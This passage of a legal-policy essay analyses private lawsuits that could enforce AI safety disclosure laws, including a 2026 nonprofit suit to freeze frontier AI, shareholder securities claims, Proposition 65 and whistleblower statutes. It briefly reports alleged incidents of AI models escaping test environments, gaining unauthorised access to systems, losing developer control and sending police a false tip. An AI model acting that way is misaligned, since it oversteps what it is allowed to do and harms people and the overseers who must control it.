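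A subscriber who sues alone has to prove that the statement was false, that it influenced the purchase and that the subscription was worth less than its price. Few people would do this for $12. A class representative has to prove the same things, and also that the claim reached the other members and that one method can measure its value to all of them. Experts often use surveys that ask people what they would pay for a product with and without the claim. If the claim concerned biological weapons, the developer's expert would find much to criticise in such a survey.

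If the class won, its $12 million recovery would equal twelve maximum penalties under SB 53. Lawyers who took a quarter of it would earn $3 million and leave each member $9. But if they estimated a 5 percent chance of winning, their expected fee would be only $150,000, which might not cover the experts' fees. Private lawyers therefore have a reason to wait until an attorney general or a journalist has uncovered the facts, and class actions would probably do more to increase what companies pay for violations that are already public than to uncover hidden ones.

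### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits brought a UCL case that avoids most of these problems by asking for no money. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco Superior Court. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who started the investigation of First Choice when he was New Jersey's attorney general.

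The nonprofits want a court order that would stop the defendants from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want an order that would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It then quotes the defendants' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned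 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits call five practices unlawful (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026)):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
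- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the 63-page complaint relies on the UCL's "unlawful" and "unfair" grounds. The plaintiffs therefore should not have to show that they relied on a false statement. They also argue that the defendants are creating a public nuisance, and they seem to be borrowing nuisance law through the UCL to avoid showing a special injury. The defendants will probably object that this evades a limit the legislature imposed. Press accounts do not mention a UCL claim based on SB 53, so the case may not settle whether plaintiffs can use the UCL to sue over violations of that act.

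### Whether the nonprofits have standing

The nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property. The main authority is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision written by Justice Kelli Evans. An association of doctors sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. An association can't rely on its members' losses under the UCL, but this one estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy by advising doctors, writing a three-page guide and asking state regulators to act.

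The court held that salaried staff time can count as lost money or property, because the organisation could have used it for something else. The organisation must have spent the time on a genuine, pre-existing mission that the practice threatened. Time spent preparing the UCL lawsuit does not count. On that basis, the court sent the doctors' case back for further proceedings.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, EconoTimes reported. The defendants can ask whether AI safety was part of the fund's mission before the incidents, and whether the fund was responding to their conduct or to a general fear of AI. The Alliance for Secure AI is obviously connected to the subject, but it would have to show what other work it gave up. The court can usually consider the injunction if at least one plaintiff has standing.

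Federal courts are less receptive to this kind of argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. That gives nonprofits a strong reason to sue in state court.

### What the judge could order

Even with standing, the plaintiffs are unlikely to get the freeze they want. The judge has broad discretion over UCL injunctions and must weigh fairness to both sides. California courts also sometimes decline UCL cases that would require them to decide complex economic policy. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) mentions that Congress may regulate AI after the Democrats' midterm victory. The defendants could cite that possibility as a reason for the court to decline the case.

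The defendants could also argue that SB 53 already permits what they do, because it regulates the release of frontier models without forbidding it. The plaintiffs would answer that requiring a company to disclose its risks does not clearly permit it to impose them. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour they cannot predict with certainty.

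Public officials have asked for similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Whether Florida's motion caused the pause is unclear, but a lawsuit can pressure a company long before a judge rules.

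Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant when the nonprofits' case was a day old, and there is no sign of a decision since. A ruling on standing could matter more than one on the freeze. If one court accepts the nonprofits' staff time as a loss, and another lets plaintiffs base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53, a watchdog group could sue a developer that fails to publish its framework. The group would need evidence that the missing framework had diverted its staff from other work, but it would not need a deceived customer. It could then ask the court to order publication, a remedy the attorney general cannot get under SB 53 alone.

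## Shareholder suits over AI safety disclosures

Shareholders can point to a fall in the share price as evidence that a false safety statement cost them money, while customers and nonprofits struggle to show any loss. Shareholders sue under federal securities law, which the provisions on lost equity in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not affect, and the sums involved can be far larger than any penalty in those acts.

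### How a safety framework ends up in a complaint

Suppose the developer that skipped its biological-weapons test is publicly traded, and its transparency report claims that it ran the test. Six months later a former employee reveals that it did not, two large customers leave, and the shares fall 15 percent in a day. A lawyer for the shareholders would quote the promise in the framework and the false claim in the transparency report, and contrast both with the employee's account.

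Without a disclosure law, the developer could have kept its promises vague or said nothing. SB 53 makes it publish both documents, and their dates help show who bought shares while the false claim was in circulation. In a post about its own SB 53 framework, Anthropic argued that the law should expressly forbid developers from lying about whether they follow their frameworks. Shareholders have to prove that the lie misled investors, but not that the developer broke such a law.

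The developer might object that it wrote the framework for regulators and engineers, not investors. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), which involved advertisements in medical journals for an epilepsy drug. The court held that such technical material can support a securities claim because market professionals may use it to value the company.

Confidential documents could be even more useful later in the case. If a developer's summary to the state in March describes an alarming test result, and its chief executive tells investors in April that testing found nothing serious, the summary helps show that the company knew the statement was false. The public can't request the summary from the state, but a court can order the developer to produce its own copy.

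### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the main federal ban on securities fraud. An investor who sues under it has to prove:

- a false statement of fact, or a half-truth;
- that the statement was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor;
- scienter, which covers intent to deceive and, in most courts, extreme recklessness;
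- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance on the statement;
- a financial loss that the deception caused.

Reliance is much easier to prove in a shareholder suit than in a consumer class action. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the company's statements indirectly, even without having read the framework.

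Silence is harder for shareholders to challenge because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. A developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would break SB 53, but shareholders would still need to identify a public statement that the omission made misleading.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fewer statements but is much stricter. It applies to the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public.

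| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement connected with trading in the shares | The registration statement |
| State of mind | Scienter | None for the company |
| Reliance | Required, but usually presumed | Usually not required |
| Who can sue | People who traded while the deception lasted | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company must disprove it |
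| Damages | The amount by which the lie distorted the price | Based on the offering price and a later price |
| Deadline | Two years from discovery, five from the violation | One year from discovery, three from the offering |

### The filters Congress added in 1995

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, over President Clinton's veto, because it thought lawyers were suing whenever a share price fell and using the cost of discovery to extract settlements. A complaint under Rule 10b-5 must now identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading and give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court required that inference to be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Discovery generally stops until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Companies can also defend vague boasts as puffery. The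 act protects forward-looking statements that carry adequate warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

These filters seriously hinder shareholders when a developer conceals what happened in its own laboratory. Unlike an attorney general, shareholders need an insider, a journalist or a public investigation before they can get the test records. If OpenAI had been publicly traded, its shareholders could have quoted the California complaint's figures of more than 80 losses of control and 27 public disclosures. But judges disagree about how much weight to give another plaintiff's unproven allegations.

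### Which developers have public shares

When SB 53 passed, only Meta and Google (through its parent company, Alphabet) were publicly traded among the five companies above its thresholds. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic did in November. OpenAI is still private, with an offering now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Rule 10b-5 also covers sales of private shares, so an investment fund that bought OpenAI shares because of a false assurance could sue. But private shares have no public market price to support the presumption of reliance, so each buyer would have to show what they read or heard, which makes a class action difficult. Investors could bring a Section 11 claim only after OpenAI has sold shares through a registration statement.

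### What a claim over Anthropic's offering would need

Anthropic's offering covered 980 million shares at $83 each, about 24 million of them sold by existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million shares under an option, which raised the total to about $93.5 billion.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's offering documents contained a false safety statement. To bring a Section 11 claim, an investor would have to find one in the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on November 18, 2026. A framework on Anthropic's website would count only if the registration statement repeated or incorporated it. A statement that was true in November and became false in January would not count. But if the registration statement claimed that Anthropic ran every test its framework required, and Anthropic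 had missed one, the company could be liable even if every executive believed the claim. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but that defense is not available to Anthropic as the issuer.

Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that investors do not care about safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) ties the company's corporate structure to its commitment to AI safety and states that its public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. The filing also contains more than 90 pages of warnings, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

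*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and downplaying the danger. I think the criticism is fair but a weak basis for a lawsuit, because the chance of a catastrophe is a matter of opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion is generally actionable only if it contains a false fact or omits facts needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors had also heard the alarming view. Before the offering, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Shareholders would have a much better case if the company had claimed to run a test that it skipped.

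The statute sets damages at what the investor paid, up to the offering price of $83, minus the value of the share when the suit begins. If the investor has already sold, it subtracts the sale price instead. Every later price below is invented, including the $60 share price on the day of the suit.

| Invented investor | Damages per share |
|---|---|
| Buys at $83 and still holds | $23 |
| Buys at $83 and sells at $70 before the suit | $13 |
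| Buys on the exchange at $110 and still holds | $23, because the formula ignores anything paid above $83 |
| Buys at $83 and sells at $75 after the suit begins | $8 |
| Buys at $83 and sells at $90 before the suit | Nothing |

If buyers still held all 1.127 billion shares at $60, the formula would give $25.9 billion. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it showed that a general slump in technology shares accounted for $15 of the $23 fall, damages on the remaining $8 a share would be about $9 billion, or 9,000 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. Actual damages would be much lower because many of the first buyers would have sold earlier. If the shares stayed above $83, there would be no damages, even if the lie was serious.

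Later buyers may also be unable to use Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors must trace their shares to the defective registration statement. Anthropic also sold shares privately at the time of the offering, and its employees and early backers held others. When these holders sell unregistered shares on the exchange, a new buyer may not be able to tell whether the shares they bought are registered. Courts apply this tracing rule strictly. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) describes a case from March in which Barclays investors lost because they had received their securities through a reverse split that the registration statement did not cover.

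It is too early to draw conclusions from the absence of a suit over Anthropic's offering. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that suits over public offerings typically come about 300 days after the offering, which for Anthropic would be September 2027.

### Alphabet's hidden flaw

The best precedent for a shareholder suit over a concealed technical failure is the case over Google+, Google's former social network. In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had given outside apps access to users' private profile data for about three years. It fixed the flaw and told nobody outside the company. According to the shareholders' complaint, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and invite comparison with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, then at its height. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, allegedly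 approved the decision to stay silent.

Alphabet's annual report had warned that privacy failures could damage its business. In its April and July 2018 quarterly reports, the company stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the Google+ flaw on October 8. Google said that the flaw might have affected up to 500,000 accounts, that there was no evidence of misuse, and that it would close Google+ to consumers. Alphabet's shares fell about 6.5 percent over three days, mostly on a day when the Nasdaq fell about 4 percent, so the two sides could have disputed how much the flaw had cost investors.

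Rhode Island's treasurer led a class action on behalf of the state's pension fund. A federal judge dismissed it in 2020, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, revived the claims over the two quarterly reports. It reasoned that a warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. The court also concluded that the flaw still mattered after it was fixed, because the danger to Google's reputation remained, and that the alleged memo supported a strong inference that senior executives knew what they were concealing. It upheld the dismissal of claims over vaguer assurances about privacy. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

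Google+ users brought their own class action over the same flaw and settled for $7.5 million, with payments of no more than $12 per person. The shareholders' settlement, at $350 million, was nearly 47 times larger. In 2023, Alphabet took in that much revenue about every ten hours, and $7.5 million every 13 minutes. The users would have struggled to prove that their data had been misused or that they had lost money, while the investors could use the share price to show their losses. New York and Connecticut said in 2018 that they were investigating, but neither seems to have brought a public case.

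An AI developer would be in a similar position if it warned that its models "could" escape a test environment after one had already done so. In May 2026 another appeals court took a narrower view of risk warnings, in a suit over the retailer Gap's plus-size clothing. According to Cornerstone Research, the court distinguished industry-wide risks, such as misjudging demand, from discrete events. An undisclosed escape would be a discrete event, though developers might answer that escapes have become common. Shareholders also can't easily claim that a company hid an incident the press had already reported. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites an ABC News report that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip. The report appeared on October 12, two weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

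### Suits over safety statements so far

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over its statements about the safety of its models. The closest examples involve vehicles. Tesla shareholders sued in 2023 over claims about the safety of its driver-assistance software, and a federal judge dismissed their complaint in 2024. General Motors shareholders sued over statements about its Cruise robotaxis, one of which had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and a judge let part of that case continue in 2025.

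Shareholder suits can also face problems later, when investors seek to sue as a class. After a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about putting safety first. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed the order that let them sue as a class. Cornerstone Research reports that their expert had not explained how to calculate the inflation in Boeing's share price "on any day of the class period". Investors in an AI company would have the same problem. For example, they would have to estimate how far the share price would have fallen in March if the market had known then about a skipped test.

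### How often investors sue, and what they win

Two consulting firms track securities class actions using slightly different definitions. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts federal cases, while Cornerstone Research also counts some state cases. The settlement figures in the Cornerstone column come from its *Securities Class Action Settlements 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026).

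| First half of 2026 | NERA | Cornerstone Research |
|---|---|---|
| New class actions | 118 | 121 |
| AI-related | 18 | 15 |
| AI-related in all of 2025 | 17 | 16 |
| Settlements | 40 | 39 |
| Median settlement | $18 million | $20 million |
| Average settlement | $54 million | $56.4 million |

AI-related cases are rising quickly, but the category is broad. Of the 15 that Cornerstone Research counted, seven concerned AI development, and most of the rest concerned data centres or hardware. All 15 included claims under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and only one added a Section 11 claim. They accounted for 13 percent of the main group of filings but 73 percent of the market value that defendants lost when the alleged truth emerged. That loss does not measure damages, because it includes falls unrelated to the allegations.

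Most resolved cases end without a payment. Of the 105 cases NERA counted as resolved in the half-year, courts dismissed 65, or 62 percent. CRA's *Securities Flash* (2026) groups cases by filing year to avoid mixing old cases with new ones, and reports that between 52 and 60 percent of those filed in each year from 2016 to 2020 were dismissed. Settlements are small relative to estimated damages, with a median of 5.4 percent for Rule 10b-5 cases in the first half of 2026.

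Even so, the threat can add a lot to the expected cost of a violation. In the earlier example, skipping a test saved $150,000 and the attorney general's expected penalty was $100,000. Suppose the violation still has a 50 percent chance of becoming known, one in ten violations that become known leads to a shareholder suit, and four in ten suits settle for NERA's median of $18 million. The expected cost of shareholder suits is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × $18 million = $360,000. The one in ten is a guess, but even at one in 50, the expected cost is $72,000, which together with the attorney general's penalty still exceeds what the developer saved.

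### Who pays, and for what

Legal scholars have long complained that much of this money just moves between shareholders. When a company pays a settlement, its current shareholders bear the cost, and some of them were victims of the same lie. A diversified pension fund may pay in one case and collect in the next, with lawyers taking a share each time. Insurance covers much of the bill, and executives rarely contribute. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the insurance industry and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered, though insurers could in theory charge careless companies more and insist on better controls.

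This circularity is less of a problem under Section 11, where a company that sold shares with a false prospectus gives back part of the money it raised. Large settlements also exceed many companies' insurance, and a public account of what executives knew can end their careers. Investors would recover less through public enforcement alone. Labaton's *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* compares $3.7 billion from class settlements in 2024 with $345 million recovered through SEC enforcement. Labaton represents investors in such suits, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the settlements were deserved.

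The second objection is that share prices are a poor guide to danger. A developer might skip a dangerous-capability test, launch early and see its shares rise. If the truth came out and the share price did not fall, nobody would have a claim for damages, even though the public had been put at risk. A disappointing data-centre contract, which endangers no one, could cut billions from a company's market value and have several law firms pursuing a case within a week. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors.

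Defenders of these suits can reply that investors do react to danger when it threatens to reduce sales, bring regulation or damage trust, as they did over Google+, even though nobody had proved any harm to users. That reply works for scandals, but I think the objection is right about a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. SB 53's penalty is small, but it applies whether or not investors react.

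Even without a price drop, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it properly. Boeing's directors settled one in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, after two 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must also balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. In a listed company, holders of at least $2 million in shares can sue to enforce that duty. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, so such a suit would probably succeed only if the board had ignored safety altogether.

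### Arbitration clauses for shareholders

A company may now be able to avoid shareholder class actions by writing an arbitration clause into its bylaws. For decades the SEC discouraged this by holding up public offerings that included such clauses. On September 17, 2025, it announced that it will no longer block a registration statement because of an arbitration clause, as Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* explains.

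SpaceX was the first major company to use the policy, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Its bylaws send disputes first to the Texas Business Court. Section 11 claims can stay there, but only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so those go on to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The bylaws also ban class actions in every forum. A small investor who lost $1,000 over a false statement about xAI's safety tests would have little reason to pursue a claim alone, though a pension fund that lost $50 million might. Even so, three large public investors objected before the offering. They were New York State's comptroller, New York City's comptroller and the California Public Employees' Retirement System, according to The Texas Lawbook.

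Courts have not settled whether these arbitration clauses are valid. In *The SEC’s Embrace of Mandatory Arbitration in IPOs*, Glancy Law, another firm that represents investors, cites provisions in the securities laws that void any waiver of compliance, and doubts that someone who merely buys a share has agreed to arbitrate. Companies can cite Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s that enforced arbitration agreements between brokers and their customers, though those customers had signed a contract.

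Whether Anthropic could require shareholders to arbitrate their claims also depends on Delaware law. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that the state allows such clauses. Others read a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate statute as requiring companies to leave at least one court open to shareholders.

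These clauses do not bind public enforcers. New York's attorney general could still sue SpaceX under the Martin Act, the state's securities-fraud law, which does not require proof of intent. Private investors cannot sue under that act.

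## Proposition 65, a disclosure law that private parties enforce

California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, lets people enforce a disclosure duty without having lost anything, whereas customers and shareholders have to show that a false safety statement cost them money. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical on a state list, which now has about 900 entries. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue a business that fails to give this warning. This makes Proposition 65 the closest working model for private enforcement of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

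### From notice to settlement

Proposition 65 gives prosecutors the first chance to bring every case. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), a private plaintiff must notify the attorney general, local prosecutors and the company, then wait more than 60 days before suing. A notice about a missing warning must include a certificate of merit, in which the plaintiff's lawyer states that a qualified expert has reviewed the evidence of exposure and that the case is reasonable. The attorney general also receives the evidence, and must write to both sides if he thinks the case has no merit. The plaintiff can still sue unless a prosecutor has already sued and is pursuing the case diligently.

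A court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The state keeps 75 percent of the penalty and whoever brought the case gets 25 percent, according to LegalFina's *Section § 25249.10*. Lawyers' fees are in addition to the penalty.

The law also makes cases cheap to bring. Once the plaintiff has shown an exposure, the company has to prove that the exposure was too small to need a warning. A plaintiff can buy a product in a shop, send it to a laboratory and leave most of the difficult science to the defendant. *Proposition 65* (2025), a lobbying paper by the California Chamber of Commerce, describes this burden of proof as "guilty until proven innocent".

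The California Attorney General's office reviews every private settlement. If the plaintiff has filed a suit, a judge must also approve the settlement after checking the warning, the penalty and the fees. Parties can avoid the judge by settling before a suit, but the office can still publish a letter calling the deal unlawful. In its *Attorney General Position on Review of Settlements* (2026), the office reminded lawyers that it does not necessarily approve of a settlement just because it does not object.

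Judges do not always follow the attorney general's advice. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), a legislative analysis, gives four examples of settlements that the attorney general's office opposed. Judges approved three of them. The office said that one of these, with the tuna company Bumble Bee, allowed mercury exposure to rise without a warning. In the fourth case, the judge agreed that the lawyers' fees were a problem but had to reject the whole settlement, which delayed the parts that protected consumers.

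Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsored AB 2577 to fix both problems. Under the bill, from January 1, 2027, a judge must also find that a settlement benefits the public, and can approve its other terms while the parties argue over fees. The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026) records no opposition.

### A small group of repeat plaintiffs

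The National Law Review reported that about 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 notices in 2024, an average of about 135 each. *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka, 2026) reports more than 5,000 notices in 2025, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* reports over 2,600 by July 2026.

The best breakdown of the money is in an older report, the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018*, which lists 829 settlements worth $35.2 million. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 77.5 percent of that total, civil penalties 17.1 percent, and payments in place of penalties the rest. The shares were about the same a year earlier. Six plaintiffs or law firms accounted for 590 of the settlements, or 71 percent.

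| Plaintiff or firm, 2018 | Settlements | Average payment | Fees and costs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodsky & Smith's clients | 147 | $19,700 | 92% | 8% |
| The Chanler Group's clients | 136 | $26,000 | 88% | 12% |
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $13,500 | 93% | 7% |
| Shefa LMV | 79 | $17,300 | 85% | 15% |
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $130,500 | 70% | 20% |
| Environmental Research Center | 47 | $93,000 | 55% | 28% |
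| All plaintiffs | 829 | $42,400 | 77.5% | 17.1% |

The first four in the table settled many small cases, mostly for fees, while the last two settled fewer, larger cases and passed on more of the money as penalties.

Totals for recent years come from critics of the law, and they conflict. CalChamber, citing the attorney general's data, reports more than 1,300 settlements worth $101.5 million in 2024, about double the amount for 2023. The American Tort Reform Association's *Hell's Angels* reports more than $42 million for 2025 by November, which it describes as a 60 percent rise. That implies only about $26 million for 2024. CalChamber's figure looks more reliable because its totals for 2017 and 2018 match the official ones. The Association also says that annual payments have risen more than 350 percent since 2020. Based on CalChamber's 2020 total of $20 million, that would mean at least $90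 million, far above the Association's own figure for 2025. Its estimate that lawyers took nearly 90 percent of the money in 2025 therefore also deserves some caution.

### Safer products and uninformative warnings

Bonta, the law's chief enforcer, credits enforcement with reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewellery, tableware and other products. A study published in 2025 provides some independent support. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit that studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed people at 32 companies, and about three-quarters said that Proposition 65 had led their company to reformulate products. The sample was small, and companies that had reformulated may have been more willing to take part.

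The same group had earlier compared levels of chemicals in blood and urine samples from a national health survey before and after California listed them. Levels of bisphenol A (BPA), used in some plastics, fell by about 15 percent after its listing in 2013, but levels of a close substitute, bisphenol S (BPS), rose by about 20 percent. This comparison cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of other pressures, such as bad publicity. Comparing California with other states wouldn't isolate the law's effect either, because a company that changes its recipe usually does so nationwide.

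BPS later became a target itself. Companies could be penalized over it from the end of 2024, and it accounted for nearly a fifth of notices in 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig. Many of those notices concerned till receipts. The California Attorney General's *60-Day Notice Search Results* shows that one plaintiff and one law firm filed near-identical notices on the same day in July 2025 against restaurants including Burgers & Beer and Buffalo Wing Star. The notices may well have led restaurants to switch to safer paper, but few restaurants had any part in choosing the chemical.

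Small businesses often settle Proposition 65 claims because defending against them costs more. The National Law Review reported that, in a case against Walmart over lead, the attorney general opposed a $200,000 fee request from lawyers who had filed well over 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7.1 million in fees and costs. The judge refused to approve the settlement. Large fees are hard to justify after so many similar notices, because repetition should make each case cheaper to prepare.

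The other common complaint is that companies put warnings on everything. A needless warning carries no penalty, while a missing one can cost $2,500 a day. CalChamber argues that consumers have stopped paying attention, but offers no measurement of this. Private lawsuits made sure that warnings existed, but for three decades most warnings told people little because they did not name the chemical. Regulators had to make them more informative, and they decided only in December 2024 that the short version must name at least one chemical, with three years to comply.

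In 2025 a federal judge also held that Proposition 65 warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when some foods are cooked, were unconstitutional because scientists disagree about the risk. The order bars both the attorney general and private parties from enforcing the warnings, National Law Review reported, and the state has appealed. A similarly broad order against an AI disclosure law would remove one of the main advantages of private suits, which is that they could continue after a court had blocked the attorney general.

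### The same design with five defendants

If California let anyone enforce SB 53 on these terms, mass-produced nuisance claims would be less of a problem than they are for restaurants. A law firm could not send 300 copies of the same notice, because SB 53 covers only about five companies, and those companies can afford to fight a weak claim. The companies would still attract plaintiffs hoping for publicity, or for a fee large enough to justify a long case.

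The attorney general's review would also work better. The office can't study 5,000 notices a year closely, but it could investigate every notice about five developers. Officials would learn of a possible violation from each notice and have 60 days to act. If they did nothing, the plaintiff could sue, and voters would have a dated record of the decision not to act.

Evidence is the weak point. A shopper can have a saucepan tested for lead, but cannot find out whether a developer ran a test on its own computers six months ago. Outsiders can see some violations of SB 53:

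- a framework that is missing, or leaves out one of the required topics;
- a new model without a transparency report;
- a redaction that the developer has not justified.

They can also test a public model to see whether a promised safeguard works, which is the nearest equivalent to sending a product to a laboratory. The results may be hard to interpret, because a model that answers one dangerous question may still meet a loosely worded framework's standard.

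A certificate of merit would make this imbalance worse. It screens out lawsuits based on guesses, but an expert who has seen no internal records can't vouch for a claim about a skipped test, even if the claim is true. Most private cases would therefore be about late or incomplete documents.

Borrowing Proposition 65's burden of proof could help. If a developer promised a biological-weapons test in its framework but did not mention one in its transparency report, the law could require it to prove that it ran the test. An honest developer should find this easy because it has the logs, and a judge could examine them privately to protect trade secrets and dangerous biological information. This would be a large improvement on the Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs must prove that a claim is false. But it might encourage developers to promise fewer tests, unless the state set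 a minimum.

The daily penalty would add little. If the developer sold the untested model for 180 days and a court counted one continuing violation, the maximum penalty would be $450,000, of which the plaintiff would receive a quarter, or $112,500. The violation would have to last 400 days for the maximum to reach SB 53's $1 million. As in chemical cases, lawyers would mostly be working for their fees, so judges would need to control those fees from the start.

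Private notices can also lead to cases brought by the state. In 2024 the attorney general settled with Mead Johnson over lead in infant formula for nearly $2 million, according to Legal Newsline's *Attorney general announces $2 million settlement over lead in infant formula* (2024). Part of the money reimbursed a private enforcer's expenses. For AI, paying outsiders or employees who help the state build a case might achieve more than letting them sue on their own.

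### Employees who sue for the state

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), in force since January 2004, lets employees sue for penalties that the state could have sought for violations of its Labor Code. The employee must first notify the state's labour agency and wait 65 days. Because the claim belongs partly to the state, an employer cannot use an arbitration clause to eliminate it completely.

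Employers complained of many of the same abuses as under Proposition 65, and prepared a measure to repeal the act for the November 2024 ballot. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to a reform that summer. An employee who sues must now have personally suffered each kind of violation alleged. Employees' share of the penalties rose from 25 to 35 percent. A company that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving notice of a complaint, such as auditing its payroll and correcting mistakes, generally pays no more than 15 percent of the usual penalty. If it takes those steps within 60 days of the notice, the limit is 30 percent.

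The personal-injury rule would defeat the purpose of an AI disclosure law, because a skipped test usually has no identifiable victim. The discount for prevention is more useful, since a developer that hired independent auditors could earn a lower penalty for an honest mistake. But the discount should not cover deliberate violations. A penalty of 15 percent of SB 53's maximum is $150,000, which only equals what the developer in the earlier example saved by skipping its test. PAGA may already reach retaliation against the employees whom SB 53 protects, because that protection is in the Labor Code, but the standard penalty of $100 per employee per pay period would matter little to an AI company.

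### Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act

The federal False Claims Act suits hidden violations better because it rewards people who know about them. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the government can investigate before the company or the public sees it. The whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. In the year ending September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 suits, and whistleblower cases produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the act.

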